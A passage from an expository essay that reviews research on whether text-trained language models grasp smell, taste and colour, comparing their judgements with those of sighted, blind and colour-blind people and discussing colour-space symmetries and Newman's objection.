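| Which of two substances smells stronger? | 74.9% | 50% |
| Which of two substances smells more pleasant? | 74.3% | 50% |
| Which of four things gives off these molecules? | 80.0% | 25% |
| How alike do two mixtures smell, on a four-point scale? | 26.0% | 25% |

In another category, the model was given a list of 138 words and had to choose all those that describe a substance. It scored 38.9% on a measure that penalises both missing words and wrong ones. In the last category, where it had to identify which smell receptors respond to a substance, it scored 51.1%.

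Makri and colleagues asked the models each question twice, once with the substance's name and once with a code for its molecular structure. Every model did better with names, by about 7 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on associations between words and don't work out smells from chemistry. For example, a model could learn from the writing of chemists and perfumers that isoamyl acetate smells of bananas.

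That is a serious weakness in a tool for designing perfumes, but it matters less for whether a model grasps smell words, because hardly anyone can work out a smell from a molecular diagram either. For example, the molecule carvone has two mirror-image forms, one of which smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

The models scored poorly on mixtures because they judged how alike two mixtures smell by how many molecules they share. For similar-smelling mixtures, their accuracy was about 85% when the mixtures shared many molecules, but close to zero when they shared few. Two mixtures can smell similar to people even with no molecules in common. The models had learned many facts about individual smells, but not how smells combine.

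Images probably contributed little to these scores, since DeepSeek's text-only reasoning model reached 58.5%, within six percentage points of the best. The benchmark doesn't show how well people would score, because Makri and colleagues took the correct answers from existing databases and left human evaluation for future work.

### Mapping smells from descriptions

Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026), in *Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions*, tested whether a model's descriptions place smells in the right relation to one another. They gave GPT-4o-mini the names of 160 substances and asked it to describe their smells. It accurately described isovaleric acid as smelling of ripe cheese and sweaty socks. They then used a second model to turn each description into an embedding and measured the distances between all 12,720 pairs.

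The comparison was with ratings published by Andrew Dravnieks in 1985. More than 100 people had smelled the substances and scored how well each of 146 descriptions fitted. Distances between substances based on the model's descriptions had a correlation of 0.345 with distances based on these ratings. Without careful tuning of the prompt, the correlation was 0.295. Asking the model directly how similar each pair of substances was gave 0.332.

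These correlations are modest, but they probably understate models' grasp of smell. GPT-4o-mini was a small model and already old by November 2026. The embeddings reflect the wording of the descriptions as well as the smells. Harada and colleagues also don't report how well a second panel would match the first, so we can't tell how far 0.345 is from the best achievable score.

Other evidence suggests that descriptions learned from text do reflect chemistry. Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, asked a small text-only Llama model to describe the smells of about 1,200 foods and drinks. They trained a separate program to use the molecules each food gives off to predict how similar the descriptions were. On foods it had not seen, its predictions correlated with the actual similarities at 0.545. For pairs of foods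 with no molecules in common, the correlation was 0.43.

The Llama model received only the names of the foods, so its descriptions must have reflected chemical differences that people had smelled and written about. Related foods also tend to share molecules, though, and a model might describe two fruits similarly just because both are fruits. Pashakhanloo and Murthy partly addressed this by also asking for descriptions based on other senses, and the molecules predicted descriptions of smell and taste best. But the study tested only predictions of the model's own descriptions, so it doesn't show how well those descriptions match what people smell.

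### Why some senses do worse

A common explanation is that languages have few words for smells and tastes. In the Mandarin norms, sight was the strongest sense for 1,409 of the 3,000 words, taste for 70 and smell for 19. With so few smell words, a learner has less evidence about how smells relate to one another.

If vocabulary is the problem, combining languages might help, since some have more words for smells than others. Makri and colleagues tried this by translating the task with 138 descriptive words into 21 languages and counting each word a model chose as a vote. They measured how often a word that fits gets more votes than one that doesn't, where guessing would score 0.5. DeepSeek's model scored 0.778 with three Germanic languages and 0.828 with all 21. The score may have risen because languages describe different aspects of smell, but averaging more answers would probably have raised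 it anyway.

Text can contain a lot about smell even when a language has few smell words, because people describe smells by their sources, such as coffee, roses or wet dogs, and write about those sources at length. But this may not be enough for models to grasp smell. Marjieh and colleagues found low scores for taste, where models received only the names of flavours.

Movement may need a different explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than sensations, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body. The Mandarin study is evidence against the first suggestion as a general rule, because every kind of movement was easier to predict from text than taste.

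The way researchers ask about movement also matters. The people who rated words for the Lancaster Norms saw a picture of the five body parts, while the models received a description. It is also easier to rate how graspable a hammer is than how much you experience an abstract idea such as justice with your torso. When Xu and colleagues used a different set of human ratings, about grasping objects, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for hand and arm movements.

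People also seem less sure how to rate words for movement. Chen and colleagues measured how consistently their raters judged the words, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. They found 0.95 for taste and 0.93 for sight, but 0.78 for the torso and 0.70 for the head. The highest correlation that any prediction of the average ratings could reach is roughly the square root of the consistency score, or about 0.97 for taste and 0.84 for the head. Disagreement among raters could therefore explain part of a low score for movement, but very little of why taste scored only 0.39.

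It doesn't explain the main result of Xu and colleagues either, because they compared models with how well individual people agree with each other. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini fell short of that standard on all 11 sense and movement qualities, but GPT-4 met it on six.

The remaining possibility is that language can't convey some of what people know through these senses. This is very plausible for experiential knowledge, but none of these studies tests it.

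For relational knowledge, the claim would be that people agree on some similarities between smells or tastes that no learner could work out from text. The best evidence for this is that the models failed on mixtures, but the questions described each mixture as a list of molecules, and people rarely write about smells that way. The models did far better when asked to name a familiar source, such as coffee or cheese, from the molecules it gives off.

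## Whether a pattern of similarities can fix which colour a word names

Even if a text-only model had learned exactly how similar people find every pair of colours, there might be more than one way to match colour words to colours that fits those similarities. If swapping red and green left every similarity unchanged, the model could not use the similarities to work out which of the two was red.

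In Søgaard's thought experiment with the radio, a program lays a map of colour words over a camera's map of colours. It can match words to colours only if the correct position fits better than every other position.

The history of the word "red" might still fix which colour the word refers to when the model uses it, but that history would not help the model pick out the colour.

### Four hues on a circle

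Suppose four hues are spaced equally around a circle in the order red, yellow, green and blue. Neighbouring hues are 10 apart, and opposite hues (red and green, yellow and blue) are 14 apart. A learner knows these distances for the four words and wants to match each word to a different hue. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this.

Most of the 24 ways of matching the words to the colours get some distance wrong. If the learner swaps only red and yellow, for example, the words "red" and "green", which should be 14 apart, are matched to yellow and green, which are 10 apart. But eight of the 24 keep every distance, and only one of those eight is correct. The learner can leave the circle as it is or turn it by a quarter, a half or three quarters, and in each case can also flip it over.

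The circle becomes less regular if red and yellow are moved closer together, to a distance of 8. No other pair is 8 apart, so the words "red" and "yellow" must go on those two hues. Two matchings remain: the correct one, and one that swaps red with yellow and green with blue. If the distance between yellow and green is then changed to 12, the swap is ruled out too, because it puts the words "yellow" and "green" on red and blue, which are only 10 apart.

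| Distances | Matchings that keep every distance |
|---|---|
| All neighbours 10 apart | 8 |
| Red and yellow 8 apart, other neighbours 10 | 2 |
| Red and yellow 8 apart, yellow and green 12, other neighbours 10 | 1 |

Irregular distances help fix which colour a word names only when they break the remaining symmetry. If the distance of 12 were between green and blue instead of between yellow and green, the swap would still preserve every distance, because it only exchanges green and blue with each other.

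### The inverted spectrum

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since Locke described it in 1690. Suppose two people look at a rainbow and use the same colour words for the same bands, but one of them has the colour experiences in the reverse order. Both learned "red" from tomatoes and blood, so they agree about what is red. The problem is whether anyone could find out that their experiences differ.

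This differs from the model's problem, because the two people apply "red" to the same things and only their experiences are in doubt, whereas for the model the question is which things the word applies to. In both cases, though, a swap can go unnoticed only if it leaves the relations among the colours unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, Harrison first raised this requirement as a problem for undetectable inversion in 1967.

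In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, the vision scientist Palmer works out which colour swaps human vision would allow. He starts with a circle of hues and considers only how similar they are to each other. Someone with a reversed rainbow would experience purple when looking at red things and blue when looking at orange things. They would still say that red is more like orange than like green, because purple is more like blue than like yellowish green. If the circle were perfectly regular, any turn or flip would be just as hard to detect.

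People can also report whether a colour looks like a mixture. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but there is a pure red that looks neither yellowish nor bluish. Yellow, green and blue each have a pure shade too. Someone with a reversed rainbow would describe what everyone calls purple as pure and what everyone calls red as a mixture, so their reports would reveal the reversal. Only eight transformations of the circle map pure hues onto pure hues, and they are the same eight turns and flips as in the four-hue example, including the one that changes nothing.

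Lightness rules out more of them. The strongest yellows are much lighter than the strongest blues, so anyone who had yellow and blue swapped would call blue the lighter colour, unless black and white were swapped as well. Palmer concludes that three swaps might still escape detection:

- red with green
- blue with yellow and black with white
- all three pairs at once

He finds a swap of red and green by far the most plausible, and gives a biological reason to think some people have it. One form of red-green colour blindness occurs when the long-wavelength cones contain the pigment that normally belongs in the medium-wavelength cones, and the reverse causes another form. A person with the genes for both would have the two pigments swapped. They would not be colour-blind, but might experience red where others experience green. Nobody has identified such a person, as one would expect if the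 swap is very hard to detect.

So human colour space is irregular, but it has at least one near-symmetry that matters a great deal for the word "red".

The vocabulary of colour is less symmetrical. A swap of red and green would turn orange into yellow-green, purple into blue-green, and pink into light green. English has basic, everyday words for orange, purple and pink, but Palmer reports that the basic colour words found across languages include none for the colours they would turn into. A model can learn this difference from text. Søgaard's program couldn't easily use it, though, because a camera's map of colours doesn't show which ones people have named. The program could match "pink" to light green unless it had other clues, such as how often each colour appears in the world.

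Even if colour space had no symmetries, its structure might not determine what anyone's colour experiences are like. *The scrambling theorem* offers a proof that any one-to-one scrambling of colour experiences is logically possible, whether or not the space is symmetrical. For example, each experience could be exchanged for another that takes over all its connections. A tomato would then produce a different experience, but the person would still call it "red" and judge it more like an orange than like a lime. Someone who thinks that similarity to orange is part of what makes an experience one of red would deny that the experiences could stay the same when their connections are exchanged.

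### Newman's objection

So far we have assumed the learner knows that the distances are differences between colours. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Max Newman (1928) asked how much a structure can reveal without even that knowledge. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the world outside our perceptions. Newman compared this kind of knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from being told about it.

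Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. Newman's example is a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, but no other pair is acquainted. These people form a ring, and so do the four hues if the relation is being neighbours on the colour circle, so you can't tell from this structure alone whether its members are colours or people.

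Newman's objection goes further. Any four things can also form a ring, even a spoon, a cloud, the number seven and last Tuesday. We can define a relation that holds only between the spoon and the cloud, the cloud and seven, seven and Tuesday, and Tuesday and the spoon. So if all we know is that *some* relation arranges things in a ring, we know only how many things there are.

An obvious objection is that a list of pairs isn't a real relation, but Newman answers that real relations are easy to find too. Suppose we label four events a, α, β and γ, and need a relation that connects a to each of the others but doesn't connect the others to one another. "Has a label from a different alphabet" is one such relation. It is trivial, but to exclude trivial relations we need a way to tell which relations matter, and structure alone doesn't provide one. Newman concludes that we must know directly what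 at least one of the relations is.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the meaning of "red" is only a position in a structure. It is less of a problem for Søgaard's program, because its designer has already chosen to compare the words with a camera's output rather than, say, a list of acquaintances. But that choice supplies information that isn't in the pattern of words. A text-only model has the phrase "looks similar to" for the relevant relation, but we can ask what connects that phrase to looking similar, just as we asked about "red".

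Philosophers disagree about how damaging Newman's objection is. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that it does not show that knowledge of structure is uninformative. *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, we know only that some suitable relations exist, which amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the other, we know how the objects are related but not which object is which, which is far from trivial. The second reading is closer to the situation of a text-only model that has learned how colours are related. Such a model would know a good deal about these relations, even though they might not identify any particular colour.

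### Matching 93 colours without labels

Experiments can partly settle whether people's judgements of colour similarity are irregular enough to pick out each colour. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing people's judgements with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

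They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who judged how different 93 colours look from one another. The two models received the colours as hex codes and rated every pair on the same scale from 0 to 7. The researchers averaged each model's five ratings of each pair.

An ordinary correlation between two such tables assumes that we already know which row in one table belongs with which row in the other. Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels and had a program find the matching for itself, using a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for the matching with the lowest total mismatch:

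GWD = min over Γ of Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

D_ij is the difference between colours i and j in one table, and D′_kl is the difference between colours k and l in the other. Γ_ik is how strongly a proposed matching pairs colour i with colour k. If the matching pairs i with k and j with l, D_ij and D′_kl should be about the same, and the formula penalises the squared gap between them.

Suppose two people both produce the distances for the irregular circle of four hues, given in the last row of the table above. If we count each pair of colours once, the correct matching has a mismatch of 0. Swapping red with yellow and green with blue gives 2² + 2² = 8, because two of the distances are off by 2. Swapping only red and yellow gives 40. The program therefore chooses the correct matching.

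If the second person instead puts yellow and green 10 apart and blue and red 12 apart, the correct matching has a mismatch of 8 and the double swap has a mismatch of 0, so the program gets all four colours wrong. The two people's distances still have a Pearson correlation of 0.86. When a set of colours is close to symmetrical, small disagreements can ruin the matching while barely affecting the correlation.

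For 93 colours there are about 10^144 one-to-one matchings, too many to check. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times from random starting points and kept the result with the lowest mismatch. They used the labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the program had matched to themselves, where random matching would get about one right.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
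|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% (85 of 93) |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% (4 of 93) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% (11 of 93) |
| Distances between red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% (5 of 93) |

GPT-4's correlation was only slightly higher than CIELAB's, but nearly every colour could be identified from GPT-4's pattern of similarities and almost none from CIELAB's. Unlike CIELAB's errors, many of GPT-3.5's paired a colour with a similar one, so its 11 correct matches understate how well it did.

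For people with red-green colour blindness, the program matched only seven colours to those of people with typical vision, and only one to GPT-4's. A difference in vision that affects some colours much more than others was enough to prevent a match.

Kawakita and colleagues conclude that the models weren't just reporting distances from a standard colour space, CIELAB. This is evidence against the simplest form of the hex-code objection, in which a model subtracts one code from another. But the test may have put CIELAB at a disadvantage, because it used the sizes of the differences between colours and not only their order, as a rank correlation does. Ratings from both people and models bunched up at the top of the 0 to 7 scale, while CIELAB distances have no such ceiling. Converting those distances to a scale that levels off, as Abdou and colleagues did, would have made the comparison fairer.

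The result is also weaker evidence about what models can learn from text than GPT-4's score suggests, because the pattern of similarities in the text-only GPT-3.5 was mostly too inexact to identify individual colours.

Still, GPT-4's result shows that people's average judgements of these 93 colours are irregular enough to tell most of them apart. Some of that irregularity may come from the choice of colours. For instance, if a set contains more greens than reds, swapping red with green changes the pattern even if the underlying colour space is symmetrical. Both tables also covered the same 93 colours, whereas a radio and a camera wouldn't provide such closely matched sets.

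Most importantly, the study matched one set of people's ratings with another, rather than words with sensations, and the two sets had nearly the same pattern. If two people's colour experiences were swapped relative to each other but they gave the same ratings, the program would still match them perfectly.

### How many named colours does a learner need?

Like irregularity in the pattern, a few named examples can fix which colour each word names. On the regular circle of four hues, showing the learner which hue is called "red" reduces the eight possible matchings of words to hues to two. Naming yellow as well leaves only the correct one. Naming green instead of yellow would not help, because both remaining matchings place green opposite red and differ only in the other two hues.

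The same reasoning works in three dimensions. If a learner knew the exact distances among all the colours, four named examples would be enough to place every other colour, provided the four didn't lie in the same plane. Real models represent the distances only roughly, so they need more examples.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether text-only models could extend a set of examples in this way. They compared the task to being lost in the woods, where someone who learns which way is north can immediately work out which way is south. If a companion points east and calls it north, the person will conclude that west is south, because they are relying on how the directions relate.

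This is the reasoning behind the rotated colour codes mentioned earlier. The examples covered the primary and secondary colours and various shades of red, and the model had to name other colours, such as navy blue. As a further control, the researchers assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations among the colours.

| Codes given to GPT-3 | First answer correct | Correct answer among top three |
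|---|---|---|
| Real | 23% | 34% |
| Rotated | 21% | 36% |
| Names assigned at random | 11% | 13% |

The largest version of GPT-2, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, scored 19%, 18% and 16% for its top three answers, so keeping the relations intact helped it little. GPT-3 did better with compass directions than with colours. After seeing examples of some directions on small grids of numbers, it had the right name for others among its top three answers 60% of the time, or 61% when the directions were rotated.

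GPT-3's colour scores are evidence that it had learned some relations among the names, but the scoring was generous. Part of a name counted as correct, so "red" was a right answer for "deep tuscan red". A model given the code for navy blue could succeed by copying "blue" from the example with the nearest code. Copying would work equally well after a rotation and fail when the names were random, which matches the results in the table. Patel and Pavlick also scored the answers by exact match and report lower scores with the same trends, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

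The examples in this test were numbers, which are as close to colour as a text-only model can get. Merullo and colleagues used real images in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They left a text-only language model and a separate vision model unchanged, and trained only a linear mapping from the vision model's image embeddings to the language model's input. The language model could then caption images and answer questions about them.

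One of the vision models was trained on images alone. It conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, about as well as vision models trained with labels or captions, but it was worse at conveying exactly which animal it was. A linear mapping is too simple to teach a language model much about how visual properties are related, so the language model probably had much of that structure already. But training the mapping took many captioned images, so people supplied far more than a handful of links between words and pictures.

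A study by Aho and colleagues, described in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, suggests that a small number of learned words can be enough when the task is easy. A program that had learned the right images for some words had to pair two new words with two new images. It chose the pairing that best preserved similarities to the words it had already learned. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 learned words and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when it learned words in roughly the order children do than in random order.

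### Matching words to pictures without any pairs

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match images to words without any named examples. For each category, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of the images and, separately, a language model's embeddings of phrases naming the category. They then searched for the pairing of image and phrase averages with the lowest mismatch, using the same measure as Kawakita and colleagues.

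With ten categories, there are about 3.6 million matchings, few enough for a computer to check them all. DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, matched 80% of the categories correctly on one set of images and 100% on another. The 51% figure mentioned earlier was lower because a program first had to group the images into categories itself.

A fairly good matching wasn't enough. In one comparison, the best-fitting matching got every category right, but two standard search methods found worse matchings and averaged only 34% and 38% correct. As with the four hues, a wrong matching can fit almost as well as the correct one.

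The researchers also tried larger sets, drawn from collections of 100 categories. They could match many sets of fewer than 40 categories accurately, but they had used the correct answers to choose categories whose relations were alike in the two models. Accuracy fell as the sets grew. Schnaus and colleagues say that existing models can't match arbitrary categories, partly because symmetries can make several matchings fit equally well. By contrast, Roads and Love found that the evidence for the correct matching gets stronger as the number of concepts grows. More concepts can break more symmetries, but they also make the search harder and require the two models to agree in finer detail.

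These were categories of objects, which differ in many ways besides colour. Cats and aeroplanes have different shapes, parts and surroundings, all of which people write about. A direct test of Søgaard's idea would match a text-only model's colour words to a camera's measurements, with no named examples and no hex codes. The model might well get all the similarities between colour words right and still match "red" to measurements of green and "green" to measurements of red.

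## Whether having the sense changes what a learner knows

Like language models, people born blind learn the word "red" from what other people say and write, without seeing anything red. Comparing them with sighted people is therefore the closest thing we have to an experiment on what seeing adds. Locke expected seeing to add a great deal. He thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that "yellow" meant a texture.

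Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, recommend colour for comparing blind and sighted people because only sight detects it. A blind person can feel that a ball is round but not that it is red.

### The colour wheel without sight

Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus Paper*, cite Shepard and Cooper (1992) and Saysani and colleagues (2018) as evidence that many blind people know red is closer to orange than to green. Ostarek and Bottini report that a map made from blind people's similarity ratings showed the usual colour wheel. So people who have never seen a colour can still learn how colours relate to each other, which is the kind of knowledge researchers look for in text-only models.

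Blind people vary in how closely their colour knowledge matches that of sighted people. Ostarek and Bottini say only that some blind people have colour knowledge very similar to that of the sighted. Banks and colleagues note that in a later study of 12 people blind from birth, average judgements about colours resembled those of sighted people, but individuals varied a lot.

Blind people may also use what they know differently. In 2007, Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill studied how blind and sighted people judge the similarity of everyday things, including fruit and vegetables. The two groups' judgements for common objects had a correlation above 0.88, and most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately. But the blind participants, even those who knew that bananas are yellow, were less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging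 which things were alike.

A blind person can know that bananas and lemons are both yellow without treating it as a reason to group them together. This is understandable, since they can't use colour to find a lemon in a fruit bowl. Similarly, a language model's embeddings often match the arrangement of colours poorly, even when the model can answer questions about that arrangement.

Brain imaging also suggests that sighted people have a representation of colour that blind people lack. Ostarek and Bottini describe a study in which people judged the similarity of colour words inside a scanner. The similarities were reflected in the activity of the visual cortex in sighted people, and of a region associated with language in blind people. In a second study, about the colours of fruit and vegetables, activity in a region towards the front of the temporal lobe reflected colour similarity in both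 groups, but activity in a colour area of the visual cortex did so only in the sighted group.

Concept empiricists, who think sensory material partly makes up a concept, can cite the activity in the visual cortex as evidence. But they also have to explain the other region, which seems to hold colour knowledge in a form that doesn't depend on having seen anything. And the scans can't show whether sighted people need the visual activity to answer the questions.

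### Which animals are white?

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, first by one aspect of appearance and then by another. The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile.

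They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles. The score is higher when people need fewer words and choose the same ones.

| Sorting by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest aspect of appearance to describe. Sighted people consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles. This suggests that blind people did not learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions.

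Kim and colleagues think blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. Blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. About half said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of sighted people chose the parrot.

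Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks are fish and have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily. Of the blind participants, 55% said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted participants.

This method fails for colour because an animal's kind is a poor guide to it. Polar bears, sheep and swans are typically white but not closely related, and being a swan doesn't imply being white. A learner has to pick up each animal's colour separately.

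The blind participants may not have picked up the animals' colours from conversation because sighted people rarely mention them, even though the colours are easy to name. People have little reason to tell each other that a swan is white, and more reason to mention a black one. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) gave their view in the title of their reply to the study: *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. Kim and colleagues had considered that people might talk about animal colours less than shapes, but knew of no evidence for it.

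A language model learns about colour from the same kind of unhelpful remarks as a person born blind, but from far more of them. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gives the right colours even for aardvarks (brown) and axolotls (pink). Smaller models sometimes answer "green" for bananas, apparently because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. So a large model can know more isolated facts about colour than a typical person born blind.

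### Why two stop signs match and two cars may not

Blind people answer questions about how colours work much better than questions about which colour a thing is. In 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people what colour various things are, why they have that colour, and how likely two things of the same type are to be the same colour. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), the blind participants understood as well as the sighted ones that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also knew that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars, because a stop sign's colour matters to its function.

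The explanations were sensible even when the colour was wrong. One participant, quoted in Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), thought polar bears are black and explained that this helps them absorb heat and stay warm.

The researchers then described imaginary objects that an explorer finds on a remote island, and asked both groups whether other objects of the same type would have the same colour. The groups again gave similar answers, although nobody could have heard of these objects before. This rules out the idea that blind people's knowledge of colour is only a list of remembered phrases such as "yellow banana". Locke's blind man, who mistakes yellow for a texture, does not describe them well.

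Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours various objects have, and put the same questions to GPT-4. They used 30 pairs of objects with similar shapes. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job but not the other, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual.

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects like the fairy tale book. When asked why, blind people mentioned what the makers wanted, such as catching a child's attention, while sighted people often mentioned books they owned. GPT-4 explained its answer about the manual by saying "Most I've seen", a phrase it had presumably learned from people who had seen manuals. So a model's explanation is a poor guide to where its answer came from.

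On average, each sighted person's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the combined guesses of 40 other sighted people. For blind people, the figure was 0.59. GPT-4's guesses had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individuals in both groups. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 doesn't fully capture human performance.

But this comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because the average of 40 people is easier to match than a single person. As with the ratings of sensory words, the correlation between two people is roughly the square of each person's correlation with the shared opinion. Two sighted people would therefore correlate at only about 0.72², or 0.52. By the same reasoning, a blind person and a sighted person would correlate at about 0.59 × 0.72, or 0.42. GPT-4's 0.50 is close to the first figure and above the second. This rough estimate suggests that GPT-4 agreed with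 a typical sighted person about as well as another sighted person would.

A finer comparison looked only at the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book had than the manual. GPT-4's correlation was 0.60 with the blind group and 0.23 with the sighted group, and the second was not statistically significant. With 30 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the gap could be much smaller than it looks. The result therefore does not establish that learning from language makes a model resemble blind people in particular.

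Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text. That version accepted only text, but other researchers, including Xu and colleagues, classify GPT-4 as trained on images. Pictures may therefore have contributed to its answers, which they couldn't do for someone born blind.

### What blind people have that a text-only model lacks

Blind people understand colour words without seeing, but this does not by itself show that language models can too, because most blind people have all their other senses.

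Blind people may use their other senses to understand colours. Locke described a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. The comparison conveys little about scarlet, but it connects the word to something the man had experienced. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. A blind person who hears that red is heavy or hot has felt weight and heat, whereas a text-only model can connect those words only to other words.

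Some words that seem visual are easier to understand through other senses than colour words are. Blind and sighted people judge the similarity of verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow" in much the same way. Ostarek and Bottini point out that these verbs differ mainly in how strong and how steady the light is, and a sound can also be strong or steady.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports signs that touch compensates for missing sight. In the study, 17 people who were blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people rated how much people experience 100 things through each sense, from 0 to 5. The two groups gave similar average ratings for sight (4.09 for the blind group and 4.36 for the sighted group), but the blind group gave higher ratings for touch (3.35 compared with 2.74). The blind participants knew roughly how much other people rely on sight,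 and touch seemed to play a larger part in their own concepts. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the ratings for sight.

Blind people also learn language by talking with others. If a blind child calls the grass blue, someone may correct her, and she can ask what colour the dog is. Kim and colleagues describe Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that her dog was golden and that only the eyes can detect colour. She had a reason to care about such facts, because the people around her used colours to tell things apart.

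A model has the advantage of learning from far more language than a person does. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would meet about 330 million words by the age of thirty, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens. So if a blind person doesn't know that flamingos are pink, that fact may still appear in the text a model trains on.

These differences limit what the studies can show about models. The studies are good evidence that a learner doesn't need to see colours to know how they are related or why things have them. They can't show that language would be enough for a learner with no senses, because every participant had some working senses.

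### People who see fewer colours

About 8% of men of European origin have red-green colour blindness. People with the condition confuse some colours that others easily tell apart, such as red and brown or pink and grey. They learn colour words from the same conversations as everyone else, so researchers can compare what colour-blind people have learned from language with what they see.

*Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier research in which colour-blind people arranged colours by similarity. Their arrangements of colour names had three dimensions: red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to light. The red-to-green dimension collapsed when the same people arranged coloured patches. They therefore knew that red is very different from green, even though the two looked much more alike to them.

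I find this more telling than the results with blind people. It shows that language can teach someone a relation between colours that they can't see for themselves. It also shows that knowing the relation doesn't enable them to recognise the colours by sight. A colour-blind man who knows how red differs from green may still mistake a red sock for a green one.

Jonauskaite and colleagues tested whether the emotions people associate with colours depend on seeing the colours. They asked 64 colour-blind men and 66 other men to choose from 20 emotions for each of 12 colours. About half saw colour names and the rest saw patches. The colour-blind men's associations correlated with the other men's at 0.82 for names and 0.80 for patches, and men with more severe colour blindness did not give noticeably different answers.

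Colour-blind people often learn to name colours correctly from other clues, such as lightness, which may explain the result for patches. Someone who works out that a patch is red can then answer from what they know about the word. The men with normal colour vision were somewhat more consistent between names and patches, so seeing the colours normally may still have a small effect.

### "The meeting made him burgundy"

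Metaphors test whether a learner can use colour words in unfamiliar ways. "Green with envy" is a stock phrase that a model could have memorised, but a learner has to work out what "the meeting made him burgundy" means. A reader might reason that burgundy is a dark red, that people go red when they are angry or embarrassed, and that the meeting must have gone badly.

Nadler, Guilbeault, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of learner in *Statistical or embodied*: adults with ordinary colour vision, colour-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT. They asked which colours go with abstract ideas and with invented words such as "gricker", and what familiar and new colour metaphors mean.

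Colour-blind adults and those with ordinary colour vision made very similar associations, which fits what Jonauskaite and colleagues found for emotions. ChatGPT did worse. According to the University of Southern California's occupational therapy division (USC Chan), it failed more often on new metaphors and when asked to reverse an association, such as by naming "the opposite of green". It also referred to bodily or sensory experience less often than people did when explaining its answers. Painters understood new metaphors best.

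Nadler and colleagues take this as evidence that people reason about colour partly from first-hand experience. The painters' results give some support to this view, but painters also read and talk about colour more than most people, and the study can't separate the effect of this from the effect of handling pigments. An interest in colour may also have led them to paint. The similarity between colour-blind and other adults counts against a simple version of the claim, in which the quality of someone's colour vision determines how well they understand colour words.

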